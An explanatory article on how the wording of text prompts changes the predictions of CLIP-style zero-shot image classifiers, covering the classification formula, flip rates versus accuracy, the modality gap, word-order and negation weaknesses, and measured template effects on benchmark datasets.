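# How Prompt Wording Changes the Predictions of Zero-Shot Image Classifiers

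## How does a text prompt become an image classifier?

A zero-shot image classifier sorts images into classes using only a text description of each class. It is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled pictures for the task, unlike an ordinary classifier, which is trained on labelled pictures of, for example, dogs and cats. The user types the class names, and one neural network converts each name into a list of numbers. Another network converts the image into a list of numbers, and the classifier predicts the class whose numbers best match the image's. The user can therefore create a different classifier by typing different class names.

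A zero-shot classifier's predictions depend on how its prompts are worded. "A photo of a dog" and "a picture of a dog" give two slightly different classifiers, which occasionally put the same image in different classes. In an ordinary classifier, "dog" is only a label for one of the outputs, so renaming it "hound" doesn't affect the predictions.

### CLIP and its training

Most research on the subject uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021, or later models with the same design. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces an embedding, a vector of fixed length (512 or 768 numbers in the best-known versions). The image encoder is either a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer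 like those in language models.

The text encoder lower-cases the text, so capital letters make no difference, and splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000 words and word fragments. Punctuation marks become tokens too, so the full stop in "a photo of a dog." is part of the input just as "dog" is. A text can have at most 77 tokens. The embedding comes from the transformer's output at the end-of-text marker.

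OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images paired with their captions. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives N × N similarities. The contrastive objective raises the similarities of the N true pairs and lowers the others. This trains the encoders to match each image to its caption among the N in the batch, and each caption to its image. The only supervision is which caption came with which image (*Generative Models*, 2026), so training uses no list of categories.

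Classification is the same multiple-choice question with different options. Instead of N captions from the web, the user offers one sentence per class.

### From class names to a prediction

Hugging Face's tutorial *Zero-shot image classification* uses the company's Transformers software library to classify a photograph of an owl. The user supplies fox, bear, seagull and owl as the label set, the full list of classes that the model can predict. The library inserts each class name into the template "This is a photo of {}." to make four prompts. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector that the library then normalises, or scales to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, which the library also normalises.

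Next comes the comparison. The cosine similarity of two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The software computes it between the image and each of the four prompts, divides each result by a constant called the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which turns the four numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. The class with the largest score is the prediction. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, write the whole procedure as

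$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $f$ is its embedding; $K$ is the number of classes; $w_i$ is the embedding of the prompt for class $i$; $\cos$ is cosine similarity; $\tau$ is the temperature, a number set during CLIP's training; and $p(y=i\mid x)$ is the score of class $i$ for this image. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole label set.

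In the tutorial, "owl" scores 0.9997 and the runner-up, "seagull", scores 0.0002, although their similarities to the image are fairly close. The ratio of two scores equals $\exp(m/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $m$ is the margin, the difference in similarity between the top class and a rival class for one image. OpenAI's released models have a temperature of about 0.01, so a ratio of about 5,000 corresponds to a margin of 0.01 × ln 5,000, or roughly 0.085, on a scale from −1 to 1. The temperature and the softmax affect how far apart the scores are but not which class comes first, since both preserve the order of the similarities.

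Each score also depends on the other labels in the list. If the user had left out "owl", the remaining three scores would have had to add up to 1, and the formula would have given "seagull" about 60% for the same photograph. The classifier can return "none of these" only if the user writes a prompt for it.

### The text encoder as a source of classifier weights

When every vector has length 1, the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the $K$ prompt embeddings are the rows of a matrix $W$, the product $Wf$ gives the similarities for all $K$ classes, so $W$ acts as a linear classifier. The last layer of an ordinary image classifier performs the same multiplication, but the rows of its matrix start out random and training on labelled images adjusts them.

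CLIP's developers describe the image encoder as the vision system and the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. Zhou and colleagues also describe the weights as "synthesized" from natural language, and *Generative Models* calls the prompt embeddings "static classification weights". The weights are static because the software can compute them once and reuse them for every image.

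Rewording a prompt changes the classifier itself. The image embedding $f$ does not depend on the prompts, so only the weights $W$ change. A new template changes every row of $W$. A new name for one class changes only that class's row, but it can still affect predictions for images of other classes, because the classifier compares the scores from all rows and picks the highest.

"Zero-shot CLIP" can therefore refer to different classifiers, even when the encoders are fixed. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) tests CLIP on ten image datasets with one prompt per class. Five datasets use the generic template "a photo of a {}."; the others use more specific ones, such as "a satellite photo of a {}." for land-use images and "a photo of a {} aircraft." for aeroplanes. For textures, it uses "a photo of a {} texture.", while Zhou and colleagues used "{} texture." For pet breeds, it uses the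 generic template, while Zhou and colleagues added "a type of pet". These choices are all sensible, but each gives a different $W$. Some users also average the embeddings of several prompts for each class.

### Flips, and why accuracy hides them

A flip is a change in the predicted class of an unchanged image when the text changes. In terms of the margin, a flip happens when some rival overtakes the class that was on top. The flip rate between two sets of prompts, A and B, is the share of images whose predicted class differs:

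$$\text{flip rate}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_A(x_k)\neq\hat{y}_B(x_k)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $\hat{y}_A(x_k)$ is the class that prompts A give to image $k$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity predictive churn when they compare a model before and after retraining. Their results on counting carry over, since two sets of prompts are two classifiers.

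Researchers mostly report accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right, but it is a poor guide to flips. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 images right with each of two prompts, A and B, as follows.

| Outcome for the image | Images | Flip? |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both | 64 | No |
| Right under A only | 6 | Yes |
| Right under B only | 6 | Yes |
| Wrong under both, with different wrong classes | 4 | Yes |
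| Wrong under both, with the same wrong class | 20 | No |

Switching between prompts A and B changes 16 of the 100 predictions, a flip rate of 16%, but accuracy is 70% with both, so a benchmark table would show no effect of wording. Six images are classified correctly only with A and another six only with B, which leaves the total number correct unchanged. The other four move from one wrong class to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

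The flip rate is at least the difference between the two accuracies and at most the sum of the two error rates. The upper bound holds because two predictions for the same image can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states this bound for retrained networks. In the example, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the case of one classifier with 90% accuracy and another with 91%, where 1% to 19% of the predictions may differ.

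Two classifiers can disagree on far more items than their difference in accuracy suggests. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained chemistry classifiers on random resamples of the same data. On their most unstable dataset, two retrained models differed by 1.5 percentage points in accuracy on average and disagreed on 21.8% of the test items. In language models, too, gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before exam questions. On one benchmark, the average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was unchanged to one decimal place, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by an average of 19.7 points. Both experiments show that accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual predictions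 change, but neither tested CLIP, so they don't provide an estimate of its flip rate.

Not every flip does harm. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) identifies "negative flips", from right to wrong, as the ones to worry about and treats flips between two wrong classes as benign. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about the number of errors, but less so for someone who files images by predicted class, since filing a mushroom under "umbrella" and filing it under "edible plants" are not equally bad mistakes. With only two classes, every flip goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the benign kind cannot occur.

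Anyone can measure the flip rate without knowing the right answers. People who use zero-shot classifiers often have no labelled images, so they cannot compute accuracy, but they can always run two templates and count the images whose predicted label changes. A low count does not prove that the predictions are good. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions put to language models, notes that an item with the same wrong answer every time never flips.

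Flip rates from different studies are not always comparable. Some researchers count an item as flipped if any of several paraphrases changes the answer, so their rate rises as they add paraphrases. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports both this rate and one that compares each paraphrase separately with the original question. It tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model that answers questions about X-rays. Among questions with three paraphrases, 12.4% had at least one that changed the answer. In the separate comparisons, the answers disagreed 4.8% of the time, and this rate stayed stable as the number of paraphrases changed.

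### Class text, pixels and words in the picture

Rewording the class text changes the vectors $w_i$ but not $f$. Two other ways of changing a CLIP prediction affect $f$ instead. One is an adversarial image, which carries small pixel changes computed to cause an error. The other is writing inside the picture, such as a sticker with the word "pear" on an apple. This is easy to confuse with rewording because it also involves words, but CLIP processes them as pixels through the image encoder, and the prompts don't change. Someone who can place such a sticker usually can't edit the prompts.

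### Where people use these classifiers, and who writes the text

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, the documentation that accompanies the model, says that any deployed use is out of scope, partly because CLIP's performance varies with the set of classes. One version of the model still had about 6.4 million downloads in one month of 2026. Many of those downloads will have been automated or for research rather than for deployment, but three practical uses are easy to find.

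Voxel51's *Zero-Shot Image Classification with Multimodal Models and FiftyOne*, a guide to a tool for managing image datasets, recommends zero-shot models for rough first labels when the categories are new or keep changing. The user writes the class names, and the software supplies a default template. The guide mentions briefly that users can override the template and that results can vary with it, but doesn't explore this further. It then compares eight models on 1,000 images and reports accuracies from 64.9% to 91.0%. The comparison cannot separate differences between the models from differences in how well the prompts happen to suit each one.

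In image search, the user writes all the text. Immich, an application for private photo collections, uses models like CLIP so that people can search with free-form descriptions without tagging anything first. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes search as the reverse of classification, because the software compares one text with the stored embeddings of all the images, whereas a classifier compares one image with several texts. Rewording a query therefore changes the order of the results rather than a predicted class. The stored embeddings depend on the image encoder, so an Immich user who switches to another model has to reprocess the whole library, while a new query requires one pass through the text encoder.

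In image moderation, users may be unable to see the class text. While investigating why the safety filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion had censored dolphins, Boykis (2022) found that it compares each generated picture with 17 fixed concept vectors in CLIP's embedding space. The filter blocks the picture if any similarity exceeds a threshold. The developers chose the concepts and, according to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, hid them on purpose to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Users whose pictures are blocked therefore can't read the class text or try another wording. Newer filters may instead put a written question to a multimodal chat model, a language model that accepts images, and apply a threshold to the probability of an "unsafe" answer. The mechanism differs from CLIP's, but *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot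 Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) likewise concludes that "the prompt is part of the predictor".

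## Why can a change of wording change the predicted class?

Rewording changes the predicted class when it raises another class's similarity to the image, relative to the top class's, by more than the margin between them. This depends on how small the margin was and how unevenly the new wording moves the prompt embeddings. The condition follows from simple algebra, but researchers have proposed several reasons why margins are small and shifts uneven, and the evidence for these varies a lot.

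### The flip condition

As before, $f$ is the image's embedding, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the prompt embeddings of two classes, all of length 1. Class $i$ is on top, with a margin over class $j$ of $f\cdot(w_i-w_j)$. Rewording changes the prompt embeddings to $w_i+d_i$ and $w_j+d_j$. Class $j$ overtakes class $i$ when $f\cdot(w_j+d_j)$ exceeds $f\cdot(w_i+d_i)$. Rearranging gives

$$f\cdot(d_j-d_i) \;>\; f\cdot(w_i-w_j)$$

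The right-hand side is the old margin. The left-hand side is how much the change of wording raises the score of class $j$ relative to class $i$ for this image. The prediction changes if any one rival meets the condition, so a longer label set gives it more chances to change.

If rewording moves both classes by the same vector, $d_j-d_i$ is zero and the margin doesn't change, however large the shift. A new template can therefore change predictions only through differences between the classes' shifts. Renaming a single class moves only that class, so no shift in the other classes offsets the change.

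The condition also rules out a flip between the two classes while the length of $d_j-d_i$ is below the margin, because $f$ has length 1 and $f\cdot(d_j-d_i)$ therefore can't be larger than that length. In practice this guarantee is weak. Suppose only class $j$'s prompt changes. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, so the guarantee covers a margin of 0.004 only if the old and new prompts have a cosine similarity above 0.99999. For the owl photograph, whose margin is about 0.085, a similarity of 0.9964 is enough.

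If rewording a prompt produces an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the old one, the embedding has moved by 0.32, or about 80 times a margin of 0.004. This doesn't necessarily change the predicted class, because only the part of the movement along $f$ affects the score. If the direction were random in a space of 512 dimensions, that part would typically be about $0.32/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.014, which is still more than three times the margin. This is only a rough guide, because text embeddings don't move in random directions.

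In an invented example, a user classifies a photograph of a crane with the labels "crane" and "heron" at a temperature of 0.01, then changes the template.

| Template | Similarity to "crane" | Similarity to "heron" | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.262 | 0.258 | crane 60%, heron 40% |
| Reworded | 0.261 | 0.264 | crane 43%, heron 57% |

Crane initially led heron by a margin of 0.004. Rewording raised heron's similarity by 0.006 and lowered crane's by 0.001. The total shift of 0.007 exceeds the margin, so the prediction changes to heron. Heron's rise alone would have been enough. Because the temperature is low, these small changes in similarity raise heron's score by 17 percentage points.

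### The narrow range of similarities and the modality gap

Even a correct caption isn't very similar to its image. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions, and measured average similarities of 0.308 to 0.320 between images and their own captions.

One reason is that images and texts occupy different parts of the embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this the modality gap. They embedded 5,000 images and captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and found that the centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart. Each set was also clustered, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes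 this gap as common in models of CLIP's design.

If those three figures describe the same embeddings, the average similarity between an image and a randomly chosen caption is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2, or about 0.15. The average for correct captions in Long-CLIP was about 0.31. Comparing two models on different captions is crude, but it suggests that the average similarities for unrelated and correct texts differ by only about 0.15. The similarities for crane, heron and every other plausible class would have to fall within that range.

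The training objective does little to widen the gaps between similarity scores. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. At a temperature of 0.01, a caption whose similarity to the image exceeded that of every other caption in the batch by 0.15 would already receive a probability of 99%, so pushing the embeddings further apart would barely reduce the loss. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Lavoie and colleagues measured the margin between the top two classes, so their results don't show how often it is as small as 0.004.

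Liang and colleagues tested what causes the gap. They trained one CLIP model on COCO from ordinary random starting weights, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. For a second model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. Both the starting weights and the training therefore contribute. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appeared in an idealised simulation without the other proposed causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including too little training and captions that carry less information than their images.

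The flip condition suggests that the gap does not also cause flips. Moving all the text embeddings by the same vector, towards the images or away from them, adds the same amount to every class's similarity, so no prediction changes. The added amounts were not exactly equal when Liang and colleagues varied the gap in CLIP, because they also moved the image embeddings and then rescaled every vector to length 1. Even so, the best gap they found improved zero-shot accuracy by only 0.07 to 2.35 percentage points on five datasets, and it was wider than the original gap on some datasets and narrower on others.

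They reported accuracy, which can hide flipped predictions, and did not reword the prompts. The gap helps explain why similarities are low, but no experiment here connects it to sensitivity to wording. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) suggest that the geometry lets small text shifts cross decision boundaries, but they tested reworded search queries and did not vary the gap.

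### Prompts that don't resemble captions

OpenAI explained that it used templates because the text paired with a training image was usually a full sentence and rarely a single word. A bare class name is therefore an unusual input, and training has done less to determine its embedding. Even "a photo of a dog." has only six tokens, while COCO captions average 13.5. On this account, a few extra words can move a prompt's embedding a long way because they turn an unusual kind of text into a common one.

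An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) provide a partial test in *PerceptionCLIP*. They altered images from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, in 13 ways, such as flipping, blurring or adding snow. They then classified the altered images with four kinds of prompt. For upside-down images, these were the plain template and the same template followed by "upside-down", by the false description "upright", or by a random string such as "iaYo5n0Dli7".

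Averaged over the 13 alterations, the correct description raised accuracy by 1.16 percentage points over the plain template, a false description by 0.57 points, and a random string by 0.64 points. So about half of the gain came from adding any text at all. For brightened images, accuracy was higher with the random string (62.0%) than with the correct description (61.4%).

Comparing true and false descriptions shows that accurate content adds about half a point. The mismatch could explain the rest of the gain, since longer prompts are closer to captions in length, but other explanations fit too. An and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their experiment can't isolate the mismatch. That would require training two models on the same images, one with many single-word captions, and comparing how they respond to short prompts.

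The random strings also show that the same text can change the scores of different classes by different amounts. Every class's prompt ended with the same meaningless string, yet accuracy changed. If the string had shifted every score equally, the ranking of the classes would have stayed the same, and so would the accuracy. A template can therefore affect the prediction even when it is identical for every class.

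### Weak word order

If word order had no effect on the text encoder's output, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" would have the same embedding. CLIP comes fairly close to this, though word order has some effect. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on images with two captions that used the same words, one correct and one with the roles or attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption in 63% of the tests on relations and 62% of those on attributes, where guessing would give 50%. When the choice was between a COCO caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the original 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

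They argue that training rarely rewards attention to word order. A batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in different orders, so the encoders can match images to captions by treating each text as a bag of words. When they shuffled the words of every caption in standard image-search tests, most models lost little performance. This shows that a model can do well on these tests without using word order, but it doesn't show that the training task caused the weakness.

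In a second, more direct experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding difficult alternatives to each batch in the form of captions with swapped words and images that closely resembled each other. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% on the COCO scrambling test and from 63% to 81% on relations. They also fine-tuned a control model without these alternatives. This shows that a stronger incentive can teach CLIP about order. It remains their hypothesis that the original model is weak at order because it lacked this incentive, since retraining CLIP from scratch was too expensive.

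Because the text encoder is only weakly sensitive to word order, rearranging a prompt moves its embedding little and is less likely to flip the prediction. The same weakness leaves tiny margins between classes that differ only in arrangement, such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". These small margins are hardly a problem when the classes are different words, such as "dog" and "cat".

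CLIP also handles negation poorly. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that CLIP gives nearly indistinguishable embeddings to "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", and attributes this largely to the scarcity of negated captions in the training data. Writing "a photo of a crane, not a heron" to separate the two classes may therefore move the crane prompt's embedding closer to those of heron pictures.

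### The weight of early words

Where a word appears in the text matters, as well as which word it is. Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions, about 47 tokens, and put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The extra sentences add no information about the image, and the text still fits within the encoder's limit. Yet every model they tested became worse at matching images with descriptions. The drop was much larger for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two Google models similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss, than for OpenAI's CLIP.

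This comes close to isolating position, because the informative words stay the same and only move later in the text, though the added sentences also give the encoder more text to process. Swapping the first two sentences is a less clean test because it changes the order in which the description unfolds as well as the position of the information. On one dataset of detailed descriptions, the swap lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy by 8.5 points. On a set of city scenes, it made almost no difference to OpenAI's CLIP, with a gain of 0.1 points when searching for images and a loss of 1.3 when searching for captions.

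Lavoie and colleagues trace the bias to training data made up mostly of short captions. They retrained Long-CLIP, leaving out the opening summary sentence of each description, sampling from the later sentences and adding blank tokens at the front. Moving the summary sentence to fourth place lowered the original Long-CLIP's score by 9.7 points, but lowered the retrained model's by only 3.5. The structure of the training text therefore affects the bias. But because they changed the text during fine-tuning, the experiment doesn't isolate what caused the bias in the original CLIP.

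All of these tests used multi-sentence descriptions. A class prompt of six to ten tokens has almost no late positions, so early-word dominance is unlikely to explain why "a photo of a dog" and "a picture of a dog" give different results. It is a more plausible cause when a long template puts the class name near the end, or when the text that distinguishes two classes comes late in a long description. Lavoie and colleagues did not test either case with class prompts.

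### Is a single shared space the problem?

Better training may be unable to fix these weaknesses. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the geometry of the embedding space rules out a fix. They consider four abilities: describing which objects are present, attribute binding (knowing which attribute belongs to which object), representing spatial relations, and representing negation. They claim that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can support even two of these at once. However, their proofs show only that the first ability is incompatible with each of the other three, leaving open whether, for example, binding and negation could coexist without the first.

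The argument about binding has two steps. An image of a car and a ball should be similar to both objects and dissimilar to everything else. Kang and colleagues write this as a maximisation, whose solution is the sum of the car and ball embeddings, rescaled to length 1. Next, they treat a red car as a car with a small shift towards the text "red". They assume that the shift has the same form for a ball. Before rescaling, this gives

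$$i(\text{red car})+i(\text{black ball}) = (1-\delta)\,[\,i(\text{car})+i(\text{ball})\,]+p\,t(\text{red})+q\,t(\text{black})$$

where $i$ and $t$ are image and text embeddings, $\delta$ is a small number, and $p$ and $q$ set the sizes of the two colour shifts. A black car with a red ball produces exactly the same sum, so the two scenes share an embedding and no text can tell them apart.

The argument goes wrong at the maximisation. The stated condition requires only that the scene be more similar to "car" and to "ball" than to any absent object. Many positions satisfy this condition, but the proof uses only one. Suppose we start from that position and move one scene a small distance $\varepsilon$ at right angles to all the existing embeddings, and move the other scene the same distance the opposite way. We then move their captions in the same way. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the objects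 remain recognisable, and each scene matches its own caption better than the other caption by about $2\varepsilon^2$. Basic description and binding can therefore coexist. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, though, the advantage is only 0.005, so a slight rewording could reverse it.

The assumption that "red" shifts every object in the same way is also doubtful. Kang and colleagues relax it by adding random noise and find that the similarity between the two scenes stays approximately 1, but their condition rules out only a similarity of exactly 1. Random noise also poorly represents the object-specific differences that training could produce. Allowing just one image and one text per concept is another simplification, but it does not weaken the argument, because a space that fails in a small world would also fail in any larger world that contains it.

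The other two proofs have similar problems. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues again place each image at an optimum, although their conditions require only that some similarities exceed others. For negation, they conclude that "not a car" must point exactly opposite to "a car". "Not a car" and "not a ball" would then be only as similar as "a car" and "a ball". They ought to be more similar than that, since both are true of most pictures. Adding one shared "not" direction to all negated texts makes them more similar to each other, and each can still be less similar to its own object than to the others.

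*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) proved earlier, under a stricter requirement, that no CLIP-like space can handle basic descriptions, negation, "and" and "or" together. The proof requires every true description to have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 to its image, and every description whose negation is true to have a similarity of −1. A classifier doesn't need these exact similarities, because it only has to rank the right class first. *SpaceVLM* (2025) also claims that a single embedding vector can't represent negation, however much data is used for fine-tuning.

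Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested binding in CLIP. They left both encoders unchanged and trained linear classifiers to identify the colour of a named object in scenes with two objects. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, these classifiers were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings. Guessing would give 12%, but an encoder trained to recognise colours without linking them to objects, a more demanding baseline, reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The image result is the stronger evidence that CLIP encodes binding because it exceeds this baseline by a wider margin.

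Koishigarina and colleagues then asked whether images and texts could share this information. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time. When they multiplied every text embedding by a single matrix, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, accuracy rose to 95%. No matrix could have separated the two scenes if they had shared an embedding. Poor alignment between the encoders is therefore a major cause of the binding failure on these scenes.

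The new alignment slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on CIFAR, another image-classification benchmark. There may be a trade-off between binding and ordinary classification, which is a much weaker claim than impossibility. The results for spatial relations conflict. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic scenes, its accuracy on a test of spatial relations stayed at about chance, but Koishigarina and colleagues report that their matrix improved spatial performance after they trained it on spatial data. They did not test negation.

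## How much do ordinary changes of wording change the result?

On ImageNet, replacing one sensible template with another usually changes a zero-shot classifier's accuracy by one to three percentage points. On some smaller or more specialised datasets, accuracy changes by more than ten points. The share of predictions that change is less certain because these studies report only accuracy.

### Early measurements with CLIP

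OpenAI reported in 2021 that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger gain for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Accuracy was 64.18% with the bare name, 66.92% with "A photo of {}." and 68.57% with the average of 80 hand-written templates. The paper's results table gives slightly lower figures of 63.94%, 66.37% and 68.31%. Allingham and colleagues also found that their software resized images slightly differently from OpenAI's, which made a large difference on some datasets, so small differences between studies may have nothing to do with wording.

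Within a single study the comparison is cleaner. Zhou and colleagues compared three prompts on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | a photo of {}. | 80.81% |
| | a {}. | 82.68% |
| | a photo of a {}. | 86.29% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | a photo of a {}. | 60.86% |
| | a flower photo of a {}. | 65.81% |
| | a photo of a {}, a type of flower. | 66.14% |
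| DTD (textures) | a photo of a {}. | 39.83% |
| | a photo of a {} texture. | 40.25% |
| | {} texture. | 42.32% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | a photo of a {}. | 24.17% |
| | a satellite photo of {}. | 37.46% |
| | a centered satellite photo of {}. | 37.56% |

On Caltech101, adding "a" before the class name gained 5.48 points, although the article adds no information about the image. Words that describe the whole dataset had uneven effects. On EuroSAT, adding "satellite" and dropping the "a" before the class name together gained 13.29 points. On DTD, adding "texture" gained only 0.42 points, and then removing "a photo of a" gained another 2.07.

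Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to argue for learning prompts automatically, so they aren't a random sample of edits. Their experiments also used CLIP's smallest ResNet, the ResNet-50, as the default image encoder.

### Which datasets are most affected

Allingham and colleagues made the same change, from the bare name to "A photo of {}.", on eleven datasets with two models, CLIP ViT-B/16 and the larger LiT ViT-L/16. LiT is a family of Google models that pair a text encoder with an image encoder trained beforehand. The table shows the accuracies Allingham and colleagues reported and the change for each model.

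| Dataset | CLIP, bare name | CLIP, template | Change | LiT, bare name | LiT, template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images of objects) | 58.59 | 65.49 | +6.90 | 76.04 | 77.25 | +1.21 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 81.38 | 87.74 | +6.36 | 94.74 | 93.38 | −1.36 |
| Caltech101 | 77.84 | 82.73 | +4.89 | 83.50 | 84.50 | +1.00 |
| Flowers102 | 63.57 | 66.84 | +3.27 | 78.71 | 80.16 | +1.45 |
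| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 53.74 | 55.96 | +2.22 | 52.46 | 57.08 | +4.62 |
| Cars (car models) | 61.60 | 63.45 | +1.85 | 90.36 | 82.07 | −8.29 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 86.68 | 88.19 | +1.51 | 93.45 | 93.10 | −0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images of objects) | 87.30 | 88.36 | +1.06 | 94.86 | 96.33 | +1.47 |
| EuroSAT | 46.90 | 47.85 | +0.95 | 25.78 | 38.97 | +13.19 |
| SUN397 (places) | 60.70 | 59.95 | −0.75 | 69.97 | 70.65 | +0.68 |
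| DTD | 44.04 | 42.93 | −1.11 | 55.80 | 56.44 | +0.64 |

The subject of the images doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect. EuroSAT had the largest change with LiT and one of the smallest with CLIP. On Cars, the template raised CLIP's score slightly but lowered LiT's by more than eight points. On average, the template raised scores by 2.46 points for CLIP and 1.30 for LiT, but these averages combine gains with losses.

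Still, the largest effects, above eight points, all came from datasets that each contain one specialised kind of image. A generic template leaves out what the images in such a dataset have in common, such as the view from a satellite, and a more specific template can add it. *DEFTS* (2026) likewise reports that CLIP's accuracy rises steadily from the bare name to "a photo of a {}" and then to templates written for each dataset. *MedP-CLIP* (2026), which presents a CLIP model for medicine, similarly reports that some templates did best on particular datasets or types of scan, and that any single template often gave inconsistent results.

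A second experiment in *DEFTS* used the subspace spanned by the text embeddings of all the classes, which is the set of directions one can build by combining those embeddings. It projected labelled images into this subspace, averaged them by class and assigned each test image to the nearest average. The choice of template made much less difference with this method. The template seems to affect mainly where each class's vector points within the subspace, and much less how well the subspace as a whole can separate the classes.

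Even the formatting of class names can matter. *Rethinking VLMs and LLMs for Image Classification* (2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 44.7% to 69.1% after a clean-up that included changing "aquarium_fish" to "aquarium fish". The clean-up also replaced some names with simpler ones, such as "plane" for "aeroplane", so the gain from removing underscores alone is unknown.

### How many predictions flip?

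None of these classification studies reports a flip rate, but their accuracies set limits on it. When "a" is added to the prompt on Caltech101, the flip rate must lie between 5.5% (the difference between the two accuracies) and 32.9% (the sum of the two error rates).

A more recent experiment gives a tighter lower limit for a group of templates. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP 2 on ImageNet with a fixed list of class names and eight templates, including the bare name. The last column below shows the reported difference from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on public data.

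| Template | SigLIP 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| itap of a {} | 84.53% | 83.95% |
| a bad photo of the {} | 83.97% | 83.27% |
| {} | 83.38% | 83.04% |
| a photo of the large {} | 82.32% | 83.16% |
| a photo of the small {} | 81.75% | 83.15% |
| art of the {} | 81.35% | 81.16% |
| a {} in a video game | 80.01% | 82.72% |
| a origami {} | 79.94% | 80.36% |

"Itap" is internet slang for "I took a picture". With SigLIP 2, the first two templates did better than the bare name, but "a photo of the large {}" and "a photo of the small {}" did worse, so adding words does not always help, even when they resemble a caption.

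Volkov and colleagues then calculated the accuracy that SigLIP 2 would reach if someone who knew the right answers picked the best template for each image. The result means that 91.96% of images were classified correctly with at least one template. The origami template got 79.94% right, so at most that share can have been correct with all eight. At least 12.0% of images, or about 6,000 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, were therefore correct with some templates and wrong with others, so their predicted class must have changed. The share of images whose predicted class changed is higher if any moved from one wrong class to another.

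This lower limit counts an image if any of the eight templates changes its predicted class, and three of those templates describe art, video games or origami. It therefore overstates how many predictions would change if a user switched between two ordinary templates. For "itap of a {}" and "a photo of the small {}", the accuracies show only that between 2.8% and 33.7% of predictions differ.

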